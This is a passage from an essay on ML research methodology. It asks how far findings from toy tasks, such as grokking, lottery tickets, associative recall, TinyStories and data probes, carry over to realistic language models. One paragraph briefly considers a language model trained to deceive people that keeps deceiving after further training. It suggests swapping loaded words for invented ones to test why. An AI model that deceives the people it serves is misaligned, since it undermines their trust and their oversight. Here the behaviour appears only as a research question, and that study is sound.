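The essay also explains why the rule behind these experiments is false. Good learners exploit the structure of their data, and language, unlike MNIST, is varied and made of discrete symbols. Some important properties, such as introspection or the ability to do AI research, may appear only in large systems. Large models also allow research methods that small ones don't, because researchers can talk to them. And anyone who wants to understand a particular model, or who can already test ideas on it quickly, has little reason to start with MNIST.

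In 2022, the author used the rule to reject the idea of explaining a network by reverse-engineering it from the ground up. The author decided that an accurate MNIST network might contain no satisfying algorithm, and never pursued this line of research. Someone who started with modular addition would probably have reached the opposite conclusion. A commenter on the essay argues that MNIST is so easy that its networks often do nothing interesting, so researchers who test ideas on it will reject good ones that need a slightly harder task and accept others that work only on easy tasks.

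### Effects that may not matter outside the laboratory

Researchers have less reason to write about toy results that led nowhere, so the successful cases are a biased sample and nobody knows what proportion carries over. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that some of the most popular deep learning phenomena hardly matter in practice. One of their examples is grokking, which usually occurs on small algorithmic datasets. They say that attempts to observe it in realistic conditions have failed, except when researchers artificially enlarged the starting weights.

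Another example is double descent, in which a network's test error falls, rises and then falls again as the network gets larger. Ordinary regularisation tends to remove the effect. A third is the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea behind the small "tickets" that Greydanus studied within networks. Finding a ticket normally requires training the whole network first, so it saves little. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis, has said he no longer thinks people should do research on lottery tickets.

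Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to keep studying these effects, but as tests of broad theories rather than as separate puzzles. Grokking, for example, showed that accuracy can stay flat while a network is still improving internally, which is worth knowing even if language models never grok. Their criticism also applies less to associative recall, because Arora and colleagues began with a failure in real text and looked for the smallest task that reproduced it.

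In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) similarly urges interpretability researchers to analyse problems that matter, instead of demonstrating methods on toy problems and hoping that somebody else will find a use for those methods. His position overlaps with the argument against explaining tiny networks first.

Yet one of his own examples of useful interpretability work depends heavily on toy tasks. He credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better language-model architectures, including H3. But H3 was also one of the gated convolutions that solved the old recall task and then did badly at recall in Arora and colleagues' language models. The example therefore supports using toy tasks as a source of ideas, as well as Potts's view that those ideas need to be tested on something realistic.

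Toy tasks are most limited when an effect depends on scale or on the meanings of words. A model with 100 million parameters can't show what happens only in a much larger one, and binary digits lack the associations of words like "lie" or "goal". If a language model trained to deceive people still does so after further training, the reason could be a general fact about how networks keep what they learn, or it could be what the model already associates with deception.

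The methods of toy tasks can help settle this, though a toy task alone can't. The researchers could replace the loaded words in the training data with invented ones, as *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* did with kinship terms, changing nothing else. If the habit were just as strong, the words would probably not be the cause, and a smaller artificial version would be worth building. If the habit disappeared, a toy version without those meanings would test something else.

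### Changing one thing at a time

This is an example of Liu's proposal to move from toy to realistic models one change at a time. If a well-understood toy model behaves differently from the realistic one, the behaviour must change at some step between them, and that step is a clue to why they differ.

Researchers can start with a toy task or simplify a realistic one. In one project that Liu supervised, an image-generating model behaved oddly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A student reproduced the behaviour with a tiny network and two-dimensional data, but couldn't tell whether the cause was the same. Liu suggested keeping the large network and reducing the photographs to ten, one for each category. In another project, a student struggled to make an artificial dataset behave like the real one before the team realised they could simplify the real data instead.

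Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments on linear attention form a path of this kind:

| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Small layers trained on random pairs | The number recalled grew in proportion to table size |
| A layer the size of one in a language model, trained on random pairs | It recalled thousands, roughly as predicted |
| A language model after ordinary training, asked to copy a passage | It couldn't do so reliably |
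| The same model after further training on copying | It reproduced long passages accurately |

The problem first appears in the third row, where the model, the task and the training all change at once. In the fourth row, only the training changes, and the problem largely goes away. Comparing these two rows gives much better evidence about the cause than comparing the first row directly with a finished language model.

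Changing one thing at a time can still mislead if two changes have an effect only in combination. Suppose a problem appears only when both the data and the network are complex. A researcher who makes the data complex first will see the problem only after making the network complex, and may blame the network. Another who makes the changes in the opposite order may blame the data. Testing all four combinations of two features is easy, but ten features have 1,024 combinations.

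Collections of simple stories fall between artificial symbols and ordinary text. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) consists of stories that language models wrote using words a small child would understand. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn to write fluent stories from it, so researchers can study grammar and plot without training a large model. But the stories are formulaic, and the text contains some odd characters. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation* later introduced SimpleStories, which varies the instructions for each story, such as its theme and style, and records them as labels, so researchers can change the mix of themes while keeping the language simple. Neither collection has an answer key, so both are better suited to studying how models learn language than to testing whether a model has found a known rule.

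Wang, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Develop Data Probes to Fundamentally Understand How Data Affects LLM Performance*, want researchers to decide in advance what would count as transfer. A *data probe* is artificial text from a random process whose probabilities are fully known. Besides the process, each probe needs measurements, testable claims and conditions under which each claim would fail. The rule for accepting transfer has two parts:

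| Does the predicted effect appear in the artificial data? | Does it appear in a matching realistic test? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Transfer supported |
| Yes | No | The result holds only for the probe |
| No | Either | Claim rejected |

The rule would prevent someone from explaining away a failed realistic test, but it requires only that the effect go in the same direction in both settings, not that it have the same cause. If a measurement can only rise or fall, an unrelated effect has about an even chance of matching. A numerical prediction such as "roughly 3,600 pairs" is much easier to prove wrong.

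Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a Markov chain, a process in which the next symbol depends only on the current state. Its *entropy rate* measures how unpredictable it is. A two-symbol chain that repeats the last symbol 90% of the time has an entropy rate of 0.47 bits per symbol, compared with 1 bit for coin tosses. The researchers trained a network with GPT-2's architecture on such a chain and varied the network's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. Because they knew the chain's probabilities, they could calculate how likely the chain was to produce each output. As they raised the temperature, the outputs went from too repetitive, to typical of the chain, to too random, as they had predicted.

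They compared this with the ordinary GPT-2, which was trained on real text. Nobody knows the true probabilities of real text, so they couldn't repeat the calculation and could only judge whether GPT-2's writing changed in a similar way. In their record of the experiment, they marked the three steps on artificial data as "checked" and the step to real text as "qualitative only".
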